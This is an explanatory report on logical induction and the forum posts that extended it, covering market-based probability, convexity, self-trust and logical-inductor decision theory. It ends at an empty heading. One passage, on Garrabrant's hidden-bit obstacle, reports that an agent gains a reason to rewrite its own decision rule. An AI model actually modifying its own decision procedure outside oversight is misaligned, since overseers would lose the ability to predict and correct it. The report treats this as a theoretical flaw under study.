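# Who has built on logical induction since 2016: authorship, publication channels and citations

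## What is logical induction, and what counts as building on it?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor set it out in the 2016 preprint *Logical Induction*. All five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the mathematical side of AI safety. The preprint contains a definition, an algorithm that meets it, and several dozen theorems about anything that meets it. Whether a later work builds on the theory or merely cites it depends on which of these it uses and how.

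### The problem of logical omniscience

Suppose someone knows exactly what program a computer is running but not what it will print. Perhaps the program's input depends on a coin toss they did not see, so they need to look at the coin and can use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs. Or perhaps the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they have not done the calculation. They then already have all the information they need, and can only find the answer by thinking more.

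Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and let φ be the statement that it is. Since φ is provable, "1+1=2" implies it, so anyone certain that 1+1=2 must be just as certain of φ. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion from the axioms of probability. A coherent assignment gives a tautology probability 1 and gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities; once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, every provable sentence counts as equivalent to a tautology. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore already know every theorem, a requirement called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this difficulty by 1950. Later proposals let a reasoner violate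 the law about implication until it has a proof that A implies B, but they don't settle what probability B should have before then.

The classical defence of the probability laws, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee a loss, and only a reasoner who obeys the laws is safe from all of them. But a bookie can beat a limited reasoner by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Garrabrant and his co-authors kept the betting argument but weakened it in two ways. They considered only bookies whose strategies are quick to compute, and they counted the reasoner as failing only if such a bookie can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

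### The criterion

The definition needs a source of proofs, a list of prices and someone to trade at them.

Proofs come from the *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on, which acts like a slow theorem prover. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

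The reasoner is a market. On each day n it gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, one for each day, where

T_n = ξ_1·(φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

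Each term means "buy ξ_i shares of φ_i at today's price", and a negative ξ_i means selling. The quantities may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but they must vary continuously with those prices, so an order cannot jump when a price crosses a threshold. The theory depends on this restriction because without it, some markets would have no price that balances them. For example, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must have some price in between at which it does neither. The traders that matter for the theory are also *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time a trader needs to write down T_n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

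Because most of a portfolio's sentences may still be undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues calculate its value in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to all sentences, that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the prover has output so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor* over that deductive process.

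Because portfolios are valued by worlds, a trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once the prover outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the portfolio is worth at least ten dollars.

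### A market that fails, and a price near 10%

If a market charges 50 cents every day for that day's sentence, and the prover will eventually prove each of these sentences, a trader can exploit it. The trader buys one share and waits for the proof, which makes the share worth a dollar and leaves the trader 50 cents up. It then buys one share of the current day's sentence and waits again. After k proofs, it is up k times 50 cents in every remaining world. The most it can ever lose is 50 cents, on the first share, and its gains grow without limit, so the market fails the criterion.

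Waiting for proofs limits the trader's possible losses. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence takes until day 2^n. A trader that bought a share every day would accumulate open shares much faster than proofs arrived, and there could always be some remaining world in which nearly all of them were worthless. Its possible losses would then have no limit. Daily buying is safe in the preprint's first example, where the market prices the single sentence "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, because one proof settles all the shares. The trader must also run in polynomial time, though the proofs it waits for may be enormously long. The preprint therefore gives it a limited number of steps each day to check whether old shares have paid off. The trader may detect a proof late, but it loses no money by this because the market charges no interest.

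The general theorem is called provability induction. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on in polynomial time, then the price P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows. This holds no matter how long after day n the prover finds a proof of φ_n.

Many sequences mix true and false sentences in no discernible order, so a price of 1 would be wrong for them. Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit is too far out for anyone to compute in time. Presumably about one such sentence in ten is true. If the market charges 5 cents a share, a trader who buys a hundred shares over time pays $5 and collects about $10. If it charges 20 cents, a trader who sells a hundred takes in $20 and pays out about $10. The price settles around 10 cents, where neither trader makes money in the long run. More exactly, P_n(φ_n) approaches p whenever the sequence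 is *pseudorandom* with frequency p, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence that is true more or less often than p. The price of each individual sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once the prover reaches its digit.

The pseudorandomness of π's digits is an assumption. Yuan noted in 2016 that it was a wide open problem whether π is normal in base 10, that is, whether its digits show even the simplest kind of statistical evenness. The theorem covers any sequence that meets the pseudorandomness condition.

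The theory grew out of work on these two cases. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the result, the institute's researchers wanted an algorithm that recognises patterns in what is provable and another that falls back on sensible frequencies where no pattern is available. They had simple methods for each, but these seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical inductors while trying to combine them, and early steps appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), an online research forum.

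### How the algorithm finds its prices

The main theorem says that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor, and the proof constructs one. It starts with a list of all efficiently computable traders. Each trader gets a budget, and its orders are shrunk whenever they could push its losses past that budget. The budgeted traders are then merged into a single "trading firm", with weights that halve at each step down the list and one more trader admitted each day. If any trader on the list can exploit a market, so can the firm, so it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit. Consider a rule that takes any set of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the firm's orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem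 guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore always stays below one dollar, which means that neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

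The argument uses very little logic. It needs an enumerable family of continuous bettors and something that gradually settles the bets, so an author can reuse it for a problem that has nothing to do with theorems.

### What follows from the criterion

To prove each of the main properties, Garrabrant and colleagues usually suppose that the market lacks it, then describe a trader who gets rich as a result. They sort the properties into twelve groups.

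- *Convergence and coherence*: the price of every sentence settles down, and the limiting prices obey all the ordinary laws of probability.
- *Timely learning*: prices come to reflect efficiently writable patterns of theorems without waiting for the proofs, as in the 50-cent example.
- *Calibration*: among sentences priced near 30 cents, about 30% turn out true, provided that the frequency of truth settles down at all.
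- *Statistical patterns*: pseudorandom sequences get their frequency as their price, as with π.
- *Logical relationships*: if exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices come to add up to 1, often long before anyone can tell which it is.
- *Non-dogmatism*: a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Conditionals*: conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom yields a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.
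- *Expectations*: the prices define well-behaved average values for uncertain quantities, such as the output of a long computation.
- *Trust in consistency*: for any computable bound, however fast it grows, the market comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that the axioms yield no contradiction within that many symbols.
- *Halting*: given an efficient way of generating programs that all halt, the market comes to expect each of them to halt, typically well before it could have run them.
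- *Introspection*: prices on sentences about the market's own current prices become accurate, and the price of the paradoxical χ approaches 50 cents.
- *Self-trust*: today's price for a sentence comes to match today's expectation of its later price.

The non-dogmatism group also includes a comparison with Solomonoff induction, the classic idealised method for predicting a sequence of observations. A logical inductor's limiting prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it.

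The preprint lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Its authors designed the criterion to guarantee only two, computability and safety from efficient Dutch books, and ten more followed from it. This makes the work convenient to build on, although the algorithm is still far too slow for practical use. An author can write "let P be a logical inductor" and use these properties without examining the algorithm.

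### Four grades of use

A work can cite logical induction without building on it, especially because the theory is so general. Each later work counted in the following sections therefore receives one of four grades.

An **extension** proves something new about logical inductors or generalises their definition. The preprint notes that the induction method would still work with linear-time instead of polynomial-time traders, though some of the properties would not hold, and that the "sentences" could instead be pixels in a webcam image. Working out which theorems hold for linear-time traders would be an extension. So would settling the preprint's open question of how a logical inductor reasons from a false assumption, such as the negation of a proved theorem.

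An **application** uses logical inductors, or their central construction, to attack another problem. MIRI gives the example of a program that infers people's aims from their behaviour, which should not conclude from a losing chess move that the player wanted to lose. A logical inductor could model the player as somebody who has not seen all the consequences of a move. This suggestion would count as an application only if someone carried it out. The definition includes the central construction because a work can borrow the fixed-point step without assigning a probability to any theorem.

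An **exposition** explains logical induction without adding a result. A **mention** cites it, but deleting the citation and the sentence around it would not remove a premise from any argument in the work.

Many works fit more than one grade. Each work gets the first grade that fits, in the order extension, application, exposition, mention. A paper that spends ten pages explaining the criterion and one page proving a new theorem about it is therefore an extension. This makes the totals generous to authors, since a small lemma earns the same grade as a large theory.

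### Three classes of author

Each author has a class, separate from the work's grade, based on their relationship to MIRI when the work appeared. **Staff** were employed by MIRI. **Affiliates** had a formal tie short of employment, such as a position as research associate. **Outsiders** had no formal tie to MIRI. The same person can therefore be an outsider on one work and staff on the next.

The line between affiliate and outsider is harder to draw. The preprint's acknowledgements name thirteen people, including Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Alex Appel and Vadim Kosoy, and also list attendees of MIRI's summer fellows program and several groups with "MIRIx" in their names. So some people around MIRI knew the theory before it was public. An acknowledgement alone does not make someone an affiliate in this report, so some people counted as outsiders were much closer to MIRI than that word suggests.

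### Two works under the rules

Yuan's post is clearly an exposition, because it proves nothing new about logical inductors. It appeared on a mathematics blog on September 19, 2016, within days of the theory's release. It explains why coherent probabilities fail for the digits of π, introduces the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, and refers readers to the preprint for every theorem. Classifying the author requires a separate check. The post lists no institution, so only MIRI's own records of staff and associates could show a tie to MIRI. An author who appears in none of them counts as an outsider.

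The discussion under the post comes a little closer to building on logical induction. A reader asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies between different parts of mathematics. Benson-Tilsen answered that if two sequences of hard sentences are efficient to write down and nearly always agree in truth value, their prices will move closer together, except where the market has some better way to tell them apart. The preprint does not put it this way, but the answer was an informal reading of the theory without a proof, so it also counts as exposition.

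*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is the borderline case, but by the rule it is an exposition. Its theorems are the preprint's, and it leaves out their proofs and the construction of the algorithm, referring readers to the preprint for both. Its five authors all give MIRI as their institution, so they count as staff. The paper resembles an extension because it came out a year after the preprint, has numbered definitions and theorems, and appeared in the proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference where logicians, economists and computer scientists meet. A tally by venue would have counted it as a peer-reviewed advance on the 2016 theory. It also contains more discussion than the preprint of how the approach differs from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

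## What did the forum posts add?

Much of the early follow-up to logical induction appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), a small research site at agentfoundations.org. Only full members could publish posts there. Other people could submit links to things they had written elsewhere, as Alex Mennen, one of the forum's writers, explained in a comment. This let outsiders share ideas with the people who had developed the theory.

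The forum was close to MIRI's daily research. In August, MIRI (2017) listed new IAFF posts in the same research updates that announced its presentation of logical induction at the TARK conference. Benson-Tilsen's guide on the forum, *Index of some decision theory posts*, links to fourteen forum posts. They include a list of desiderata, an open problem and "A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors", so people evidently posted unfinished and unsuccessful work.

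In 2018 the Alignment Forum, which shares its posts with the discussion site LessWrong, replaced the IAFF. It now holds the old posts and comments, but some names were lost in the move, and one long technical comment from 2016 is now credited to "IAFF-User-184". Neither forum sends posts to referees. If anyone checks the arguments, it is readers, in the comments. The posts range from complete proofs to ideas that their authors expected to fail.

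### Averages and limits

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. The question was whether logical inductors form a *convex* set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* (Garrabrant, 2016) gave a short, complete proof that they do not.

Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and for each day n let φ_n be the sentence "P_n(φ_n) < 1/2". Each φ_n is a new copy of the paradoxical χ, so P's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P_n(φ_n). We can use the preprint's algorithm to build a second market, P′, that admits every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). P′ is still a logical inductor, because the traders that can't exploit it include all the ordinary polynomial-time ones.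 But its stronger traders have time to compute P_n(φ_n) and check whether φ_n is true, so the prices in P′ approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

Under the average of P and P′, φ_n then costs about 75 cents when it is true and about 25 cents when it is false. Anyone can tell from this price whether φ_n is true, but the price stays about 25 cents off the correct value. A trader with very little computing power can exploit this by buying a share whenever the price is near 75 cents, selling one whenever it is near 25 cents, and waiting for the prover to settle the sentence before trading again. Each round eventually earns the trader about 25 cents.

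One commenter asked whether the limiting prices might form a convex set even though the inductors do not. A reply under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, which came out of a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, rules this out by counting. There are only countably many logical inductors, and so only countably many lists of limiting prices. But any two different lists have uncountably many weighted averages, so most of those averages cannot be the limit of any inductor. The thread leaves open whether the averages with computable weights are limits, and whether two inductors could safely be averaged if the traders in each market could see the other's prices. Seeing those prices would remove the difference in strength that the counterexample depends on.

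A week earlier, Garrabrant (2016) had posted a question that turned out to be harder, in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*. The preprint's self-trust theorem covers prices on later days that a program can specify, but not the limiting price P_∞(φ), which need not be computable. Garrabrant asked for a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic such that the axioms prove that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and today's expectation of P_∞(φ) comes to match today's price P_n(φ).

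The existence proof alone is easy to get by adding a clause to the algorithm that sets every price to 0 forever if the prover ever finds a contradiction. Since the axioms are consistent, the clause never runs, but it lets the axioms prove that a limit exists whether or not they are consistent. The price of a trivially true sentence approaches 1, but the axioms prove only that its limiting price is 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. The market's expectation of that limit therefore approaches the probability it gives to consistency. By non-dogmatism this probability stays below 1, because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so the expectation and the price converge to different values.

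IAFF-User-184 proposed a different clause, under which the prover would keep adding mutually consistent sentences after a contradiction, so that the market always had some coherent theory to learn. The commenter posted a proof that this works, but later marked one paragraph of it as false. A modified proof worked only when the axioms included the claim that arithmetic is inconsistent, which the commenter took as a sign that the construction was broken. The gap seems to be that arithmetic can prove that prices are far from their limit on only finitely many days, but can't prove which days those are. The same comments sketch a proof of a more limited result, that assuming arithmetic is consistent does not, in the long run, change today's expectation of a price on any computable future day. No one in the thread answers Garrabrant's own question.

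### Bets on things other than theorems

In January 2017 Vanessa Kosoy reformulated logical induction without reference to logic. Kosoy replaced truth assignments with the points of any compact Polish space X. Examples of such spaces are the set of all assignments of truth values to a language, the set of all infinite strings of bits, and the set of all infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Each day the market outputs a probability distribution μ over X. A shrinking sequence of closed sets X_0 ⊇ X_1 ⊇ X_2 ⊇ ... replaces the theorem prover, and X_n contains the points still possible on day n.

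A trader's order is a function τ(μ, x), which gives the payoff at the point x of the portfolio it buys when the market's distribution is μ. The trader pays what the market expects the portfolio to be worth, so its net gain at x is

τ(μ, x) − E_μ[τ(μ)].

As in the preprint, a trader's order must vary continuously with today's μ but may depend on earlier days in any way. Kosoy shows that for every such order, some distribution μ puts all its probability on the points where the portfolio pays most. The trader pays the expected payoff under that μ, which equals the maximum payoff, and so cannot gain at any point. The proof replaces Brouwer's theorem with a Kakutani-type fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that return a set of values instead of a single one. The preprint's budgets and trading firm then carry over, and for any countable family of traders there is a market that none of them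 can exploit.

Kosoy proved all of this in an appendix to the post. This setting needs no separate construction for expectations, which in the preprint are built from prices on many sentences. But it leaves out computation entirely, so the theorem establishes that a suitable market exists but gives no way to calculate its prices.

In a later comment Kosoy also gave a bound for finite times. The criterion only forbids unlimited profit in the long run, so it allows a trader to make a large profit early on. But the firm as a whole never gains, so one trader's winnings must come from the others' losses, which are limited by their budgets. For example, suppose the kth trader has weight 2^(−k), and this is multiplied by 2^(−c) for a copy with a budget of c dollars. All the copies of all the traders can then lose at most $2 in total, after weighting. If the third trader's net loss has never reached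 $1, its copies with budgets of $2 or more trade without restriction, and their total weight is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. One-sixteenth of its winnings is therefore at most $2, so it has won at most $32. The bound holds on every day, but it doubles with each step down the list of traders.

None of this makes the calculation practical. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, another forum post, compares the method with Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference is efficient for a modest number of hypotheses if each can efficiently compute its own probabilities for the next observation. Finding prices that balance even a modest number of efficient gamblers looks intractable, though the post does not prove this. Kosoy's forum work is also the clearest case of a forum result becoming a paper. Kosoy (2017) applies these markets to forecasting with models that describe only part of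 an environment.

Mennen stayed closer to the original definition in August 2017. The preprint's deductive process is computable, so it cannot include random bits or other uncomputable data. Mennen allowed for such data by giving a trader's strategy for day n everything the deductive process has output by day n−1 as input. The trader counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in n plus the total length of that output. For example, if a sensor produces one bit a day, the language can include a predicate S, where S(n) means "the nth bit is 1", and the deductive process can output either S(n) or its negation on day n. The market can then learn about the sensor and arithmetic together. Mennen wrote that a natural modification of the preprint's algorithm meets the new criterion, but gave no proof. The post is still an extension because it generalises the definition.

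The most unusual reconstruction is *Bounded Oracle Induction* (2018), by an author who posts as Diffractor. It starts from *reflective oracles*, which are proved to exist using Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this randomised program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even for programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. Diffractor used a version limited to programs with bounded running time to build a market whose prices form a probability distribution over bit strings.

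To produce a string, the algorithm usually picks a random program to act as the trader and a budget b with probability 2^(−b). The trader outputs a condition that the true string should satisfy, and the algorithm then samples from its own distribution, restricted to strings that satisfy the condition. This definition is circular because the algorithm samples from itself, but the oracle makes it consistent. If the trader may have overspent its budget or runs out of time, the algorithm imposes no condition. With probability 2^(−(t+3)) on day t, the algorithm ignores the traders and outputs a uniformly random string, which keeps every string's probability large enough to estimate.

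Trades work like bets at a racetrack. The trader spreads one dollar over the possible strings, and if the true string is x, it receives T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the amount it placed on x and P(x) is the market's probability of x. Diffractor showed that this kind of betting is closely related to buying shares. For example, if the market gives a condition B a probability of 25%, the trader can spread its dollar over the strings that satisfy B, in proportion to the market's probabilities. It then receives $4 if B is true, for a profit of $3, and loses its dollar if B is false. Buying four shares of B at 25 cents each has the same result.

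Every such bet corresponds to a purchase of shares, but the converse holds only if the share trader never risks more than a dollar in a day and its trades are quick to evaluate as well as to write down. Diffractor showed that no trader within the time limit can exploit the market, and gave the arguments in a companion post, *Oracle Induction Proofs*. All but two of the traders in the preprint's proofs meet the restrictions. The exceptions are a trader used for conditioning on new axioms and one used for a form of calibration. Diffractor conjectured that suitable replacements exist, in which case oracle induction would have all the good properties of logical induction. The post leaves open both this conjecture and another, that some trader of each kind can exploit the other kind of market.

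### Choosing actions

An agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions has to estimate what would happen if it took each available action, including the ones it will not take. If the agent can work out from its own source code what it will do, then to consider any other action it must assume something false, and almost anything may seem to follow from that assumption. Decision theorists on the forum call the resulting errors *spurious counterfactuals*.

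In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed giving each trader in a logical inductor (also called a Garrabrant inductor) a possible action as input. The trader trades on what the world would be like given that action, so the market produces a separate set of beliefs for each action. The agent compares its expected utility under these beliefs and acts. The algorithm then judges the traders on the trades they made for the action the agent took. Benson-Tilsen credited the ideas to Garrabrant and possibly others. The scheme served as a baseline, but Benson-Tilsen offered no theorem and remarked that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

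*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) showed that such reasoning can go badly wrong in a very simple choice. An agent can take $5 or $10. Let A_n be the amount it takes on day n and let its utility be U_n = A_n/10, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on each action. It takes $5 if the estimate for $5 is strictly higher, and otherwise takes $10.

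To see how the failure happens, suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It trades in *conditional contracts*, which are bets that are cancelled if their condition turns out false.

1. The trader uses its wealth to push the expected utility conditional on taking the five to about 0.5, and the expected utility conditional on taking the ten to about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these estimates much.
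2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
3. The contracts about the five come due. They were accurate, since the five really is worth 0.5, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The contracts about the ten are void because the agent did not take the ten. They were wildly wrong, but the trader loses nothing on them either.
5. The trader still has all its money, and can do the same thing the next day.

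The agent takes the five forever. Its market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion only prevents traders from making unlimited profits, and this trader makes none. The argument shows only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the five. If starting wealth were distributed differently among the traders, the agent might well take the ten. But a designer who knows only that the market meets the criterion has no guarantee that it will.

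A reader asked whether one could bankrupt the bad trader by giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, and it is not enough for the market to give that action a positive probability. Eisenstat also pointed out that this example is easy to fix. The definitions imply that taking the ten yields a utility of 1, so a market that is propositionally consistent and gives probability 1 to everything already proved cannot price that conditional at 0. The five-and-ten case therefore only illustrates the obstacle, which is serious in problems where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

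Garrabrant considered making the agent explore. It takes the five whenever the market gives that a probability below some small ε, and likewise for the ten. The bad trader then faces real tens and loses its money, and the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days. An obvious drawback is that an agent with many decisions to make may do something disastrous on the days when it explores. Garrabrant thought another problem was worse: taking an action to explore can have different consequences from taking it because it looks best. To show this, the post changes the utility to

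U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000,

so that the agent gets a small reward for the money it takes and a much larger one if the market expected it to take the five. Suppose it nearly always takes the five. It earns about (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 a day. On the rare days when it explores, the market still expects the five, and the agent earns about (10 + 100)/1000 = 0.110. Experience therefore favours the ten. The agent switches, the market learns to expect the ten, and its earnings fall to about 0.010. Switching back for a single day would only bring in 0.005, so the agent stays there. The same mechanism leads it to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it.

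Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even when the predictor can foresee the exploration. A random bit b_n is visible to the agent but not to a very powerful predictor, whose probabilities are Q_n. The utility is

U_n = (A_n + b_n·100·Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

When the bit is 1, the large reward depends on what the agent would have done had the bit been 0, which it can no longer influence. When the bit is 0, no large reward is available. Taking the ten therefore looks better in both cases, and an agent that always takes it earns 0.010. An agent with the policy "ten if the bit is 1, five if it is 0" would earn 0.110 half the time and 0.005 the other half, an average of 0.0575. Before seeing the bit, an agent would want to bind itself to that policy, so it has a reason to rewrite its own decision rule, which Garrabrant regarded as a bad sign for any decision theory. The post compares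 the situation to keeping secrets and playing poker, where it can help to act as one would have acted with different information.

A Bayesian agent can use a known solution, *updateless decision theory*, in which it ignores the observation and uses its original prior to choose a complete policy. A logical inductor has no such fixed prior. Its beliefs about mathematics change as it computes, and its earlier prices may reflect too little mathematical knowledge to evaluate a policy. Benson-Tilsen's index lists the related open problem of finding a prior over logical facts that is very easy to compute but performs well once updated on the results of computations.

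*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) took up the obstacle about untaken actions. The theory had first appeared in an earlier paper, so this forum post corrected a paper instead of leading to one. The agent starts with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns the utility it would earn. Each day the agent applies a "reality filter", which keeps only the models that, when given the agent itself as input, return about the utility it actually receives. From the remaining models, the agent picks the one that predicts the highest utility for a well-chosen strategy, then plays that strategy. If the agent earns less than the model predicted, the model is less likely to pass the filter next time.

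An agent of this kind does not need to explore. It also does well in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which a weak predictor pays the agent up to a million dollars if it expects the agent to choose action 1, while action 2 always adds a thousand. An exploring agent learns to choose action 2, because the predictor cannot foresee the exploration, so action 2 always seems to pay more. In an accurate model, the policy "always choose 1" affects both the predictor's calculation and the agent's choice, so the agent expects the policy to earn the million dollars and follows it.

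Optimism can make the agent keep shocking itself if its list of models is infinite. Suppose that in each model, a button gives the agent n electric shocks and then rewards it forever, with a different n for each model. After every shock, there is still a model in which the rewards begin with the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. This is why the list has to be finite. The theory also does not handle sequences of decisions or the hidden-bit problem in Garrabrant's post.

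Diffractor also found that a theorem in the earlier paper was false. According to the theorem, the agent's best-response rule does at least as well as every strategy on its list. In one counterexample, the agent chooses between a plain box and a shiny box that is itself worth $10 to the agent. An accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box the agent will not take. From past rounds, the agent can calculate that always taking the same box, plain or shiny, would have earned roughly $500 a round. Instead, it takes each box about half the time and makes about $5 a round.

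The post then conjectured that the theory performs well in environments without this sort of trap. Four weeks later, the follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), gave a counterexample from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The agent sometimes uses a model in which it can safely go straight. Its opponent is an identical agent and does the same, so they crash. Diffractor noticed that in this model the result of plugging in an action differs from what one should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. These are roughly the estimates used by causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which explains the title. A second filter removes models where the two estimates differ.

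The rich trader in the five-and-ten problem could corrupt conditional estimates, so Diffractor multiplied the discrepancy by the probability that the agent will use the model. If the agent will almost certainly not use it, the product is close to zero and the model passes, though the conditional estimate may be nonsense. With this change, Diffractor proved that the agent's average shortfall, compared with the best response to the true environment, goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the list and passes both filters, and that the market learns its average utility and the average behaviour of the best response. Diffractor called the first assumption the largest obstacle to a more general result, since the true environment might pass the filters only if they tighten extremely slowly. The forum posts therefore added a positive theorem about decisions with logical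 inductors, but its assumptions leave much of the problem unsolved.

Other attempts had less success. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposed another definition of counterfactuals, meant to handle Agent Simulates Predictor, but its author later added a warning that the article had major flaws. *Logical Inductor Lemmas* is more technical and proves results needed for a post on logical inductors and correlated equilibria, a standard solution concept in game theory. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) argued that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because a bookie can exploit an agent for which they differ. Demski called the post a brain-dump and still thought that agents following this rule do silly things in some problems.

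### Markets without a fixed logic

The later posts focus more on markets as a general model of rational belief. The preprint had shown that one particular simulated market is a logical inductor. In August 2019, John Wentworth argued for a converse, that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market of traders.

If a trader T cannot exploit a set of prices, those prices can stand in a market where a second trader, M, always takes the other side of T's orders, because the orders cancel. This fails only if M goes bankrupt. M's losses are T's gains, which have a ceiling because T cannot exploit the prices, so M stays solvent if its starting budget is above that ceiling. Wentworth extended the argument to all polynomial-time traders at once, as long as their total budget is finite. Strictly, their combined gains need a ceiling too, which one can arrange by giving later traders small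 enough weights. The proof shows that such a market can have the given prices, not that it must, since M's orders would cancel T's at any other prices too.

A commenter pointed out that Wentworth's version is an ordinary market, with a buyer for every seller, whereas in the preprint's algorithm a combined trader trades only with a market maker. Economists and philosophers use "cannot be exploited" to justify treating an agent as having a single utility function. Wentworth's version also led Wentworth to think that a weaker form of this condition may describe a market of sub-agents.

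Abram Demski's "Radical Probabilism", from August 2020, connects logical induction with the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational person changes their beliefs by becoming certain of some proposition and conditioning on it. Jeffrey thought that beliefs could also change rationally without the person becoming certain of anything. Logical inductors make this easier to picture. Their prices can change because traders have had more time to compute, and still no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. Demski's argument is philosophical and does not depend on a new theorem.

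In *Market Logic I*, Demski (2025) observed that the market in the 2016 preprint approximates classical probabilities only because its rules assume classical logic. The preprint builds in this assumption through the worlds it uses to value portfolios, where an earlier draft had used explicit exchange rules. If a share of S costs 50 cents and a share of its negation costs 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of each for 19 cents and exchange them with the market maker for 20 cents. Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of one dollar. The theory therefore gives no independent reason to think that a rational agent's probabilities for S and not-S should add up to 1.

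According to Demski, Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In that version, the prices of S and not-S don't have to add up to a dollar unless one conditions on "S or not-S". Demski wanted to go further and assume no logic at all. In *Market Logic I*, the goods can be anything with a price between 0 and 1 dollar, and logical relations come from trades that nobody could lose by. For example, a certificate that pays if it rains tomorrow is always at least as good as one that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning, so a holder of the second should accept the first in exchange, just as "rain and cloud" implies "rain". A dollar corresponds to "true", since no good can be worth more. Selling a good short while holding a dollar as collateral corresponds to "not". If the good is priced at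 G, this position is worth 1 − G, which is the negation rule of Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic.

Demski wrote this post quickly, said the definitions were incomplete and asked for corrections. The sequel, *Market Logic II* (2025), appeared the next day. In its comments, a reader compared it with a market they had described in 2023, which relied on the identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Shares in that market had uncertain, all-or-nothing payoffs, whereas Demski's goods can take any value in between, so "or" has to mean something like choosing the more valuable good.

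## What did the papers add?

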